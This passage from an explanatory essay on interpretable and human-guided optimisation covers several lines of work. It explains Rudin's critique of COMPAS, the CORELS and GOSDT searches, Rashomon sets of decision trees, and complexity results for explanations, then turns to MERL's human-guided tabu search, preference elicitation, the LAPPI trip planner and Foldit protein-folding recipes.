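Rudin points out that COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it correctly. She also notes that longer forms are more likely to contain typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one error. With three entries, the figure is about 3 per cent.

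She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in which each column means something. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by no more than 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced, and correcting these improved the predictions far more. Her claim about tabular data in general looks weaker than it did in 2018, because the foundation models in the TabArena ranking now beat readable models on most datasets. But her policy proposals don't depend on the general claim, because they would apply case by case. She suggests that the law could forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder law could require anyone who introduces a black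 box to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. COMPAS would have failed the stricter test in Broward County.

It is hard to say what a readable model would be in image recognition, since a short list of rules about pixels makes no sense. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of photographs from its training set. It might match a bird's head, throat and feathers to those of known clay-coloured sparrows and add up the similarity scores to identify the bird. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones from which her colleagues built them. The similarity scores determine the output, so they are more than a post-hoc explanation. But the layers that compute the scores are as unreadable as in any other network, and the user can't learn what made two patches of feathers similar.

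Commercial interests are another obstacle. A company can hardly charge for each use of three rules that fit on a card, and the only solution Rudin sees is policy, such as paying developers a lump sum to publish a model. Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that people can only improve a well-designed score by improving what it measures, as when a borrower becomes more creditworthy. Her reply is weaker for inputs that merely correlate with the outcome. A defendant who moves house less often because the questionnaire asks about it has not necessarily become less likely to reoffend.

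Biased data pose the hardest problem, because even a readable rule inherits the bias. The Broward records show new charges, not new crimes. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, the people who live there will have more prior offences and more new charges on record for the same behaviour. A rule about prior offences will then look accurate partly because the same policing shaped both its input and the outcome. The asthma rule had a similar fault, which doctors caught because they knew how hospitals treat asthma patients. To catch the fault in the Broward rules, a reader would likewise need to know how the records were produced.

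### Finding the best list

Readable models are also harder to find. A rule is either in a list or not, so the small adjustments that train a neural network don't work on rule lists. Finding the best short list is therefore a combinatorial problem, like finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

CORELS gives every list a score and looks for the lowest:

score = error + λ × number of rules

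The error is the fraction of training cases that the list gets wrong, and λ is the penalty for each rule, which the user chooses. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects a net 1 per cent or more of the cases. Each round on the Broward data used about 6,217 people for training, so the rule would have to correct at least 63 more people than it newly gets wrong. A rule that corrected a net 50 people would lower the error by 0.008 but raise the penalty by 0.01, so it would be left out. The lists above come from runs with λ = 0.005, where a net 32 people is enough, so the same rule would be included.

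Before the search, CORELS needs a set of conditions that rules can use. For the Broward data it had about 122, some of them single facts ("more than three prior offences") and some pairs of facts ("18 to 20 and male"). Each rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the people it applies to, so CORELS doesn't have to search over predictions. But the order of the rules matters, because each person gets the prediction of the first rule that fits. There are therefore 122 × 121 × 120 = 1,771,440 possible lists of three conditions and nearly 25 billion lists of five. The penalty limits the length, but not by much. Predicting the more common outcome for everyone gives an error of at most 0.5, and at λ = 0.01 a list only reaches a penalty of 0.5 when it has fifty rules, by which point the number of possible lists has a hundred digits.

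Branch and bound makes this manageable. CORELS builds lists from the top down, one rule at a time. Later rules affect only the people whom earlier rules haven't matched, so they can't correct the opening rules' mistakes. The opening rules' error plus their penalty is therefore a lower bound on the score of any list that begins with them.

Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.360, and the program is testing two opening rules that already misclassify 33.5 per cent of the training cases. Adding their penalty of 0.02 means any list that begins with them scores at least 0.355. A third rule would raise this to at least 0.365, which is worse than 0.360. The program therefore checks the two-rule list itself but skips every longer list that begins with the same two rules. There are 120 such lists with three rules, 14,280 with four and 1,685,040 with five.

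Angelino and colleagues found several more ways to cut the search:

- Two openings with the same conditions in a different order catch the same people, so the program pursues only the better order.
- A rule that catches less than a fraction λ of the people can't repay its penalty, whatever it predicts.
- Some people have identical recorded facts but different outcomes. Every list must get the smaller group wrong, so the program can add those mistakes to the bound in advance.

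When no openings remain, the program has either scored or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the best one it found is optimal. Proving this usually takes much longer than finding the list. On records of weapon searches by the New York police, with 46 conditions and λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list in 0.008 seconds and needed 70 seconds to finish the proof. With λ = 0.0025, which allows longer lists, the times were 56 seconds and nearly 27 minutes.

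The proof holds only for the training data, the chosen penalty and the chosen set of candidate conditions. Overfitting was minor here, since accuracy on the Broward training data was at most about 0.01 higher than on new cases. The choice of candidate conditions may matter more. Published versions of the Broward list differ on whether the second rule covers ages 21 to 22 or 21 to 23. A reader might mistake such an age limit for a finding about young people, when it depends on how someone divided the ages beforehand.

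### From lists to trees

A rule list is a decision tree that branches on one side only. Full trees are more flexible, and there are far more of them. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, quote a figure of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ for trees that use at most four yes-or-no questions per person, chosen from 20. Counting up from the bottom of the tree gives this number. Before the last question, a path has used three of the 20, so it can either end there or use one of the remaining 17, which gives 18 possibilities. One level up, it can either end or use one of 18 questions, with 18 possibilities for each answer, which gives 1 + 18 × 18² = 5,833. The next level up gives 1 + 19 × 5,833², or about 646 million, and the top level gives the total.

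The traditional methods avoid this search by being greedy. They choose the question that best separates the outcomes, then repeat this within each branch without revising earlier choices. This fails when questions are informative only in combination. If an outcome depends on whether two answers match, neither question helps by itself, so a greedy method may include neither.

GOSDT, a program for finding optimal sparse trees, minimises the error plus a penalty for each leaf, a point where the tree stops and predicts. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes how GOSDT combines bounds with dynamic programming. GOSDT treats each group of people who could end up together in some branch as a separate problem. Asking about age and then sex can lead to the same group as asking about sex and then age, so the program solves that problem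 once and reuses the answer. It also keeps upper and lower bounds on each group's best score, and drops a question when the lower bounds of its two branches add up to more than the score of the best known tree.

### Choosing among nearly equal models

An optimal tree may be better than the next best by too little to matter. If the second-best tree misclassifies two more people out of 6,000, there is no good statistical reason to prefer the best one. The models within such a margin make up the Rashomon set, a name that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. Xin and colleagues define the set for trees as all those whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. If the best score is 0.360 and ε is 0.05, the set includes every tree that scores 0.378 or less.

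Rudin used the idea to explain why accurate, readable models might exist in so many fields. She argued that if the data allow a large and varied set of good models, the set probably includes some simple ones. She did not present this as a proof, and a large set could still consist entirely of complicated models.

TreeFARMS, which Xin and colleagues built, lists the entire set for sparse trees. It first runs GOSDT to find the best score and computes the threshold from it. It then searches again, dropping a branch only when its lower bound exceeds the threshold, so it also keeps trees that score nearly as well as the best one. To save memory, it stores parts of trees instead of whole trees. If a question has three acceptable subtrees on one side and four on the other, and every combination stays under the threshold, the program can represent twelve trees with seven parts. On a benchmark called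 Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds. A method that samples good trees at random found 488 distinct trees in the same time, and most of the trees from such methods weren't in the set.

The size of a Rashomon set depends heavily on the settings. For the COMPAS data, a penalty of 0.005 and a margin of 15 per cent give 10¹² trees. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) used a penalty of 0.01 and a margin of 5 per cent and got 1,365 trees.

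Even 1,365 trees are too many to read one by one, so Wang and colleagues built a browser program that arranges them by their questions. The display is a set of rings. Each segment of the innermost ring stands for a possible first question, and its width shows how many trees begin with that question. The next ring divides each segment by the second question, and so on outwards. A user can click on a segment to see only the trees that share those questions, filter the trees by accuracy, depth or the features they use, open several side by side, and save some with a note explaining why.

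These tools let a person choose a model for reasons that aren't in the data. Wang and colleagues imagine a data scientist who thinks that bail decisions shouldn't depend on age or sex. All 1,365 trees use prior offences, and more than half begin with them. Thirty-three trees use neither age nor sex, and she picks one of these that is accurate and easy to remember. A learning algorithm that returned a single tree would probably have given her one that used age, and she wouldn't have known that a nearly equal alternative existed.

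The scenario is hypothetical, and it shows what the set contains but not how well people choose from it. The uneven pattern of mistakes could well remain whichever tree she chooses, because all 33 still rely on prior offences, which differ by race in these data. Trees that are almost equally accurate overall can also disagree about individuals. For some defendants, the prediction will therefore depend on which tree somebody happened to prefer, which is a good reason to record that preference.

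Recent work has mostly reduced the computation needed to find the sets. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that produces the trees from best to worst, so a user who wants only the top hundred can stop there. PRAXIS, the method of Heile and colleagues, is faster but does not guarantee a complete set. For each possible question, it quickly fills in the rest of the tree with a good but not necessarily optimal completion, and drops the question if the result exceeds the threshold. It can therefore miss trees that belong in the set, because a better completion might have stayed under the threshold. Heile and colleagues report that it recovers almost all of them, using far less time and memory than earlier methods. They prove that its running time grows in proportion to the number of trees in the set, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the data, whereas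 the earlier methods can take exponential time per tree. This matters because good trees are so rare. They cite an estimate, for collections of models far larger than the one counted above, that even a large Rashomon set makes up about 10⁻³⁷ per cent of the whole.

Others have found new uses for the sets. *REALITrees* (2026) applies them to active learning. Trees that fit the existing labels equally well may disagree about an unlabelled case, and labelling that case would show which trees to drop. Heile and colleagues list work that uses Rashomon sets to make predictions more robust and to measure how much a feature matters across all good models rather than in just one. TreeFARMS, TimberTrek and PRAXIS come from overlapping teams that include Rudin, so independent tests of these methods would be welcome.

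### The cost of questioning a model

Anyone can follow a short decision tree from the first question to the prediction. But a defendant may want to know which facts about them were enough to determine the result. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a person that determines the model's output, whatever the other facts are. A minimum sufficient reason is the smallest such set.

An invented tree with three questions first splits people by whether they are under 25. For people aged 25 or over, it predicts a new charge only if they have more than three prior offences. For people under 25, it also predicts a new charge if they have more than three prior offences. If they have three or fewer, it splits them by sex and predicts a new charge only for men.

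The rules predict a new charge for a 22-year-old man with one prior offence after he answers all three questions. We can find the minimum sufficient reason for this prediction by holding some of his facts fixed and checking whether changing the others can alter the result.

| Facts held fixed | A change that alters the output | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25, male | None | Yes |
| Under 25, few prior offences | Make him a woman | No |
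| Male, few prior offences | Make him 40 | No |
| Under 25 | Make him a woman | No |
| Male | Make him 40 | No |
| Few prior offences | Make him 40 | No |

The minimum sufficient reason for the prediction is that he is under 25 and male. His short criminal record made no difference, although the tree tested it and an explanation read off his path would include it.

Three facts give only eight sets to check, counting the empty set and the full one, but each further fact doubles the number. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how the difficulty of such questions grows with the size of the model. It proposes calling one type of model more interpretable than another if questions about it are easier to answer in this sense. The results below are for models with yes-or-no inputs, and "easy" means solvable in polynomial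 time.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that alters the output? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some facts are fixed, how many of the possible inputs give a "yes"? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

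Every label except "easy" marks problems with no known polynomial-time method. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, and for coNP-complete problems, a proposed counterexample is quick to check. The corresponding label for counting problems is #P-complete. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed answer can require a large search. Finding the smallest sufficient reason from a neural network is a problem of this kind. For a tree, checking a proposed reason is easy, and only finding the smallest one is hard.

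Smallest reasons are easy to find in linear models because each input contributes separately. One can rank a person's facts by how strongly each pushes towards the actual output, and take them from the top until the rest could no longer reverse it. Counting is harder, because many combinations of weights can add up to more than the threshold. Trees are better for counting, so neither of the two readable types is easier to question overall, but neither is ever harder to question than a neural network. Barceló and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest change is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of six. Their proof applies to networks whose weights have limited precision, and it relies on an assumption that complexity theorists consider plausible.

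These results concern the worst case as models grow, and Barceló and colleagues don't present them as a definition of what people find understandable. The difficulty matters little for a short tree, because only the facts that the tree tests can affect its output. A tree that tests ten different facts has at most 1,024 sets to check, which a computer can do almost instantly. A penalty on size therefore makes a model easier to query as well as easier to read. In a tree with several thousand tests, a person could follow any single path and still have no practical way to find the smallest reason for the result.

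Later papers have extended the same questions to other models, including additive models in *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025). *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Wäldchen and colleagues that the task is still very hard when a reason only has to fix the output with high probability, at least for models in the form of logical formulas.

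*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers global sufficient reasons, which are sets of questions whose answers determine the output for every possible person. A model has only one global sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed, although a single person can have several such reasons for their own output. Suppose that two different sets of questions each determine every output, and that two people give the same answers to the questions the sets share. A third person who answers the first set as the first person did and the second set as the second person did must get the same output as each of them, so all three outputs are the same. The shared questions are therefore enough, and at least one of the original sets contained more than it needed. For the tree above, the global reason consists of all three questions, even though two facts were enough for the man of 22 and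 having more than three prior offences is enough on its own.

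## Human-guided search for delivery routes and schedules

Programs such as CORELS and GOSDT search for the best readable model on their own, and people see only the result. In the Human-Guided Search project at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, researchers built glass-box algorithms, which a person can redirect during a search. The project started with delivery routes around 2000 and later covered factory schedules, diagrams, packing problems and protein shapes.

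### What people know and what they see

A route-planning program compares solutions by an objective function, such as the number of trucks and the distance they drive. *Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009), a survey of the project, gives two main reasons for involving a person. People often know about constraints and preferences that the objective function leaves out. They were also better than computers at visual perception and strategic thinking at the time, so they might notice structure that the algorithm missed. Klau and colleagues also expected people to trust a solution more if they had helped to build it, but still wanted experiments on this.

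An objective function can leave out a great deal. Chimani, Lesh and colleagues (2004), in *A Case Study in Large-Scale Interactive Optimization*, describe a potential customer who planned a year of cargo flights by hand, with 69 aircraft, 13 airports and more than 3,600 delivery requests. The customer had rejected a fully automatic system because it gave them too little control. The planners also knew things that they might have struggled to explain, let alone encode in a program.

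The project's first program relied more on people's ability to spot structure. Local search gets stuck at a local minimum, where no single small change improves the solution. In *Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000), the computer found local minima, while the person chose where to search and helped the search escape poor ones.

### Marking what may move

The first program plans routes for several trucks. Each truck has a limited capacity, and each customer accepts deliveries only at certain times. The screen shows one complete solution, with every truck's route in its own colour. The user can move a customer to another truck by hand, start a search and stop it at any point, or go back to an earlier solution.

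The user steers the search by giving each customer a high, medium or low mobility. In *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) explain that the search may move only high-mobility customers, and only to routes without any low-mobility customers. A medium-mobility customer therefore stays on its route but doesn't prevent the search from adding others to it.

Suppose four trucks serve 25 customers each. The search can move any of the 100 customers to any of the three other routes, which gives 300 single moves, 44,550 ways to move two customers and 4,365,900 ways to move three. If the user thinks that two of the routes are already good and gives their customers low mobility, only the other 50 customers can move, each to one other route. That leaves 50 single moves, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. The computer has fewer than 1/200 as many three-customer moves to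 check, but it will miss any improvement that involves the two fixed routes.

Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2002), in *Human-Guided Tabu Search*, extended this rule to other problems. Every change must start from a high-mobility element and leave all low-mobility elements alone, while medium-mobility elements can shift to make room. Their example is a row of seven items in which the search can only swap neighbours. Item 3 has low mobility, items 5 and 6 have medium mobility and the rest have high mobility. If the items start in numerical order, item 3 stays put, items 1 and 2 can swap, and items 4 to 7 can take any order that keeps 5 before 6. This allows 2 × 12 = 24 of the 5,040 possible orders. (Klau and colleagues give 12, apparently forgetting that items 1 and 2 can swap.)

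### Tabu search

The program from 2000 checked every move, then every pair of moves, then every triple. Klau and colleagues added tabu search, a form of local search that can leave a local minimum. At each step it makes the best change available, even if this makes the solution worse. It then puts the elements it has just changed off limits ("tabu") for a number of steps so that it doesn't undo the change.

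Suppose a van can drive at most 20 km and should deliver as many packages as possible. Customers A, B and C live next door to one another 10 km east of the depot, and D, E, F and G live next door to one another 8 km west of it. Each customer expects three packages. The search starts with a route that serves A, B and C, and it can add or remove one customer per step.

| Step | Change | Distance | Packages |
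|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20 km | 9 |
| 1 | Remove A | 20 km | 6 |
| 2 | Remove B | 20 km | 3 |
| 3 | Remove C | 0 km | 0 |
| 4 | Add D | 16 km | 3 |
| 5 | Add E | 16 km | 6 |
| 6 | Add F | 16 km | 9 |
| 7 | Add G | 16 km | 12 |

Ordinary local search would never leave the starting route, because adding a western customer would make the trip 36 km long and removing any customer would mean delivering fewer packages. The table shows tabu search with a memory of five steps. If the memory lasted only one step, A would be available again at step 3, and the search would put A back instead of removing C.

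In the MERL version, this memory uses the same mobilities that the user sets. After each step, the program takes the high-mobility elements it has just changed and temporarily sets them to medium. It also counts how often it has changed each element, and if it keeps changing the same few, it briefly sets those to medium too, so that it has to try others. The user sets how much variety to require on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier version instead had users set a weight that traded variety against cost, which they found hard to understand. While learning, users can watch the search step by step, with its mobilities shown in the same colours as their own.

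On a map with hundreds of customers, tabu search would rarely remove the whole eastern group as it did above, because at most steps some other change would lose fewer packages. Removing one or two of the three neighbours doesn't shorten the route. But a person can see on the map that the whole group is a long detour. Klau and colleagues recommend removing such a group by hand, giving it low mobility so that the search can't put it back, and restarting. Most attempts to escape a local minimum by hand didn't lead to a new best solution, but a series of attempts often did.

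### Guided against unguided search

Klau and colleagues tried guided tabu search on four problems:

- Delivery is the van problem above, with 300 customers.
- In Crossing, the aim is to rearrange a layered diagram so that as few of its lines as possible cross.
- In Jobshop, the aim is to order tasks on a set of machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible.
- Protein is a simplified folding problem, in which a chain must lie on a grid with as many water-repelling units as possible next to each other.

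The researchers tested outside participants only on Delivery and Crossing. Seven students from selective universities trained for two to four hours and then completed 80 ten-minute trials, half with tabu search and half with the older exhaustive search. For comparison, unguided tabu search ran on the same problems for two and a half hours.

On average, unguided tabu search took 61 minutes in Delivery and 79 minutes in Crossing to match ten minutes of guided tabu search. Unguided tabu search took only 29 and 25 minutes to match ten minutes of guided exhaustive search, so people got better results guiding tabu search than guiding exhaustive search. The table compares the 20 guided tabu sessions on each problem with unguided runs of different lengths.

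| Length of unguided run | Delivery: guided result better / equal / worse | Crossing: guided result better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 0 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 minutes | 10 / 0 / 10 | 11 / 3 / 6 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 0 / 12 | 10 / 2 / 8 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 0 / 16 | 9 / 2 / 9 |

The averages are somewhat misleading. In Delivery, unguided search had overtaken half of the guided results after 20 minutes, and a few very good sessions account for much of the 61-minute average. In Crossing, nine guided results were still ahead after 150 minutes, but by only 2.3 crossings on average, while those that had fallen behind trailed by an average of 6.9. Some participants also did consistently better than others.

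In another experiment, experienced users, including some of the researchers, tried to improve solutions that had already been through five hours of unguided tabu search. Lower scores are better.

| Problem | Trials | Starting solution | After 30 minutes of guided search | After 10 more hours of unguided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 4 | 61.46 | 60.86 | 60.94 |
| Crossing | 8 | 253.13 | 251.13 | 250.75 |
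| Jobshop | 6 | 958 | 952.33 | 954 |

Klau and colleagues concluded that half an hour of human guidance improved the solutions slightly more than ten further hours of computation. This holds for Delivery and Jobshop, but in Crossing the unguided search did better on average, apparently because it found a much better solution to one problem.

For Protein, the researchers report only an anecdote, in which one of them took less than an hour to improve a solution that had taken five hours. Users generally found this search hard to guide, although players of the online game Foldit also work on protein shapes. But using the interface led the researchers to a better automatic method. Rearranging the chain by hand was tedious, so they wrote a move that shifts one unit and pulls its neighbours along. According to Klau and colleagues, unguided tabu search with this move found new best solutions for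 the three longest chains in the literature.

Scott and colleagues tested individual skills on the truck-routing program with three experienced users. The users had to set mobilities, pick out customers worth moving and decide when to stop a search. They could find promising areas and manage the computer's effort. But the researchers cautioned that this didn't prove people are better than automatic methods, because a program might one day set the mobilities using the same strategies as people.

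### Benchmarks and better solvers

Researchers compare truck-routing programs on the Solomon benchmarks, a set of problems with 100 customers each. On the problems that the MERL researchers used, the best known solutions needed 11.5 trucks on average. Their program, from 2000, averaged 11.88 trucks after 90 minutes of unguided preparation and 90 minutes of guidance, as good as any single algorithm published up to 1999. Without guidance, it averaged 12.06 trucks after 20 hours. Guidance therefore closed about a third of the gap between the unguided result and the best known solutions.

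People also did well at packing rectangles into a strip of fixed width. After two hours of unguided search, the packings were on average 3.3 to 4.3 per cent taller than the optimum, depending on the set of problems. Users brought this down by one percentage point in about 15 minutes, and they succeeded on all 15 problems. But there was only one trial per problem, and the users knew the target score.

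These results show that some people can guide some searches well, which was all Klau and colleagues hoped to show with their students. The results don't show that guided search beats the best automatic methods. On the smaller Crossing problems, five minutes of unguided tabu search left 37.9 crossings on average, while standard graph-drawing methods left 36.63 and the optimum was 33.13. The code was also unoptimised and ran on a 1,000 MHz PC, so an hour of that computation would take far less time today.

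Solvers have improved too. *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP* (2020) describes an open-source program for truck routing without time windows. In a table of results for 14 problems with roughly 100 to 160 customers, the program matches the best known solution on 12 and comes within five units of distance of it on the other two. A person could hardly improve on these results by spotting a better route. *KAYROS* (2026) presents a solver that handles more realistic constraints, including time windows and travel times that change during the day. In 2009, Klau and colleagues left open whether guidance would matter more or less as algorithms got faster. On standard routing problems of the size in that table, it probably matters less.

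A solver can't satisfy a constraint that nobody has entered, however fast it is, so the airlift program let planners correct a schedule by hand. A correction could temporarily break a rule, and the next search would repair the schedule without undoing the correction. Planners could also add requests or change deadlines. A year of flights doesn't fit on one screen in useful detail, so the search changed only the part of the schedule in view. Chimani and colleagues also made the search avoid large changes for small gains, because the pilots and airports might already have their schedules for the following week.

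### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Much of the work on interactive optimisation in 2025 and 2026 concerns this missing information. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a planner who wants to balance a route's duration, fuel use and familiarity to the driver. Comparing two routes is easier than stating how much each factor matters, so the planner compares pairs of routes and the program infers the weights from those choices.

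Suppose one route takes 8 hours and 40 litres of fuel, and another takes 9 hours and 34 litres. A planner who chooses the longer route must value an hour at less than 6 litres. If the planner then chooses a route of 8 hours and 40 litres over one of 9 hours and 37 litres, an hour must be worth more than 3 litres. After enough answers, a solver can use the estimated weights to plan new routes. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) notes that such methods rely on weighted sums because solvers often can't handle more complicated formulas. Weighted sums may therefore misrepresent a planner who would accept a 9-hour route but never a 10-hour one.

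Other methods do not use weights. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) describes a planner that shows the user a route and lets them say what to improve. The planner then searches only among routes that are better in that respect. Any route it returns is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route is better in one respect without being worse in another. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) proposes estimating preferences from summary statistics of solutions and the circumstances in which they arose.

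How people are asked for their preferences also matters. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of asking in a study with 360 people. Ratings can drift over a session, and choices between pairs yield little information and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They recommend having people rank several options at once and indicate how strongly they prefer each to the next. Their tasks involved text summaries and image colours, so the advice may not apply to routes, which take longer to compare.

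All these methods need a list of options or measurable goals to begin with. Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, use a language model to help people set up the problem itself. In their trip planner, the user describes what they would like to see in a city, and GPT-4 suggests places. The user picks some of them. GPT-4 then scores each place from 0 to 10 for how well it suits the user and estimates how long a visit would take. Google Maps supplies the walking times, and the user sets a time limit. A conventional solver chooses the places and their order to maximise

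total score − 0.1 × total time

within the limit. The small penalty on time mainly decides between routes with similar scores. The user can then change the request and run the solver again. Unlike in the MERL programs, the user changes only the problem and never sees or steers the search.

Twelve people each planned three walking trips in cities they had never visited, with 20 minutes to plan each trip. They used LAPPI with a single language model for one trip and LAPPI with two language models for another. For the third, they used Google Maps and a spreadsheet, and could also use Google Search and ChatGPT. The trips had to last between 7 and 10 hours, including visits. All 24 LAPPI plans kept to this limit, but four of the 12 plans made without LAPPI ran over 10 hours.

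The participants also filled in an 11-item questionnaire, and both versions of LAPPI scored significantly higher than the ordinary tools on five items. People found planning more efficient and easier, thought the suggested places fitted their preferences better, had more confidence in the finished plan and considered the route more sensible. The other six items showed no significant difference. They included enjoyment and whether the finished plan reflected the person's preferences, the main thing LAPPI is meant to improve. Ratings of how well the plan reflected preferences were already high with the ordinary tools, and 12 people are too few to detect a small difference. Using two language models instead of one made no significant difference to any item.

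Kuroki and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without a solver on the same 24 problems. Its plans kept to the time limit in 23 of them but included only 3.1 places on average, compared with about 4.5 for LAPPI. LAPPI's plans also had higher total scores, as expected, because its solver maximises almost exactly that score. GPT-4 was an old model in 2025, so a newer one might come closer to LAPPI without a solver.

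LAPPI can still miss preferences that don't fit the kind of problem its designers chose. For example, a user might ask for an early lunch, which requires a time constraint that the trip planner doesn't have. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that the language model could eventually write such constraints itself. The program also doesn't explain why it leaves a place out, which one participant wanted to know.

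## Foldit players searching for protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The MERL project's protein problem confined the chain to a grid, but a real protein can twist at almost every link. Most proteins work only once they have folded into a particular shape. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but determining the shape by experiment is slow, so they would like to predict it.

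A natural protein generally settles into the shape with the lowest energy. Energy falls when water-repelling amino acids pack together inside the protein, and rises steeply when two atoms come too close. If each amino acid could take three positions, a chain of 100 would have 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) possible shapes. In *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, Cooper, Khatib and colleagues (2010) estimated that even a small protein can be adjusted in around 1,000 separate ways. The energy formula they used almost always gave the true shape a lower value than any wrong one, so the main difficulty was finding that shape. Local search often gets stuck because most changes to a compact protein push atoms into each other.

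Holzinger used protein folding as an example of a problem that needs a person in the loop. He called it NP-complete because a related task, threading, is NP-complete. In threading, a program looks for the best way to lay a sequence along the known shape of another protein. That result doesn't show how hard it is to find a shape from scratch. Computer scientists have also proved that the grid version of folding is NP-hard, but natural chains are unlikely to be the worst cases. They can fold in microseconds, and evolution has probably favoured sequences that fold reliably, which are the only ones a prediction method has to handle.

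### Pulling, shaking and wiggling

The energy formula comes from Rosetta, a program from David Baker's group at the University of Washington. Baker recalls in the interview *Protein designer David Baker* that volunteers used to let the group use their home computers, which showed the protein folding as a screen saver. Some wrote in to complain that the computer was folding badly and they could do better. The group turned the screen saver into Foldit, an online game in which the score is the negative of Rosetta's energy.

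Players and computer share the work through a set of tools:

| Tool | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pull | The player drags part of the chain |
| Rubber band | The player ties two parts together, and later automatic moves draw them closer |
| Freeze | The player fixes a part so that automatic moves leave it alone |
| Shake | The computer rearranges the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone |
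| Wiggle | The computer makes small adjustments throughout the protein to lower its energy |
| Rebuild | The computer tries new shapes for a stretch of the backbone |

Freezing works like low mobility in the MERL programs. The screen also marks clashing atoms, empty pockets and water-repelling parts that stick out into the water, so a player can see where the energy is high. The developers simplified Rosetta's routines to make them fast enough for play. For example, Rosetta normally optimises all the side chains together, whereas "shake" optimises one small neighbourhood at a time. The player can watch the result build up and cancel at any time, which makes the search a glass-box algorithm.

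### Ten blind puzzles

Cooper and colleagues tested players on ten proteins before the structures of those proteins, or of any related protein, were public. They compared the players' best-scoring model with the best-scoring model from an automated Rosetta protocol that had the same starting point. The table shows how far each model was from the structure later found by experiment. Distances are root-mean-square averages over the backbone, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

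| Amino acids in chain | Players | Rosetta protocol | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.4 | 4.5 | Players |
| 102 | 1.8 | 3.7 | Players |
| 116 | 3.5 | 4.3 | Players |
| 158 | 4.5 | 5.2 | Players |
| 136 | 5.7 | 6.6 | Players |
| 81 | 3.3 | 3.5 | About equal |
| 135 | 3.5 | 3.3 | About equal |
| 105 | 2.6 | 2.3 | About equal |
| 36 | 6.9 | 5.8 | Rosetta |
| 118 | 10.6 | 5.7 | Rosetta |

Cooper and colleagues count five wins for the players, three ties and two losses, though only the first two wins are large. They play down the losses because Rosetta's models were still basically wrong, but by that standard the players' win at 5.7 Å shouldn't count for much either.

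In the first puzzle, the starting model had two neighbouring strands swapped. To correct this, a player had to pull much of the protein apart and temporarily accept a higher energy, as tabu search also allows. The top player worked through these high-energy shapes over about two hours and ended close to the true structure. Rosetta's protocol also tried some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energy was too high, and its final model was slightly further from the true structure than the starting one. Only 8 per cent of players managed the swap, so the result reflects the ability of the best players.

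In the second puzzle, players picked the model nearest the true structure from ten starting models and improved it. The protocol, given the same ten, didn't get as close. Players were also good at turning a misplaced section so that its water-repelling parts faced inwards. They had much more trouble when a puzzle began with a fully stretched chain, which has no visible mistakes to correct. A few could fold a whole protein from there, but National Geographic reported that most struggled. One player told the magazine that experience meant noticing which areas of a structure "don't look right".

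### Skill written down as recipes

That kind of skill is hard to teach or program. The developers reasoned that players understood their own strategies best, so they gave them a way to write small programs, called recipes, instead of trying to learn the strategies from records of play. In *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011) studied how players used recipes over three and a half months in 2010, during which 568 players wrote 5,202 of them. Players could copy and modify any recipe its author had shared. Researchers have since automated this process with language models.

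The most popular recipe, Blue Fuse, was a modified copy of another player's recipe. It weakens the repulsion between atoms to about a twentieth of normal and shakes the side chains. It then restores the repulsion, wiggles the protein into a nearby low-energy shape, repeats the cycle with other settings and keeps the best result. While the repulsion is weak, atoms can slide through positions where they would normally collide, and the protein becomes more compact. Full repulsion then pushes it apart again, often into a better arrangement.

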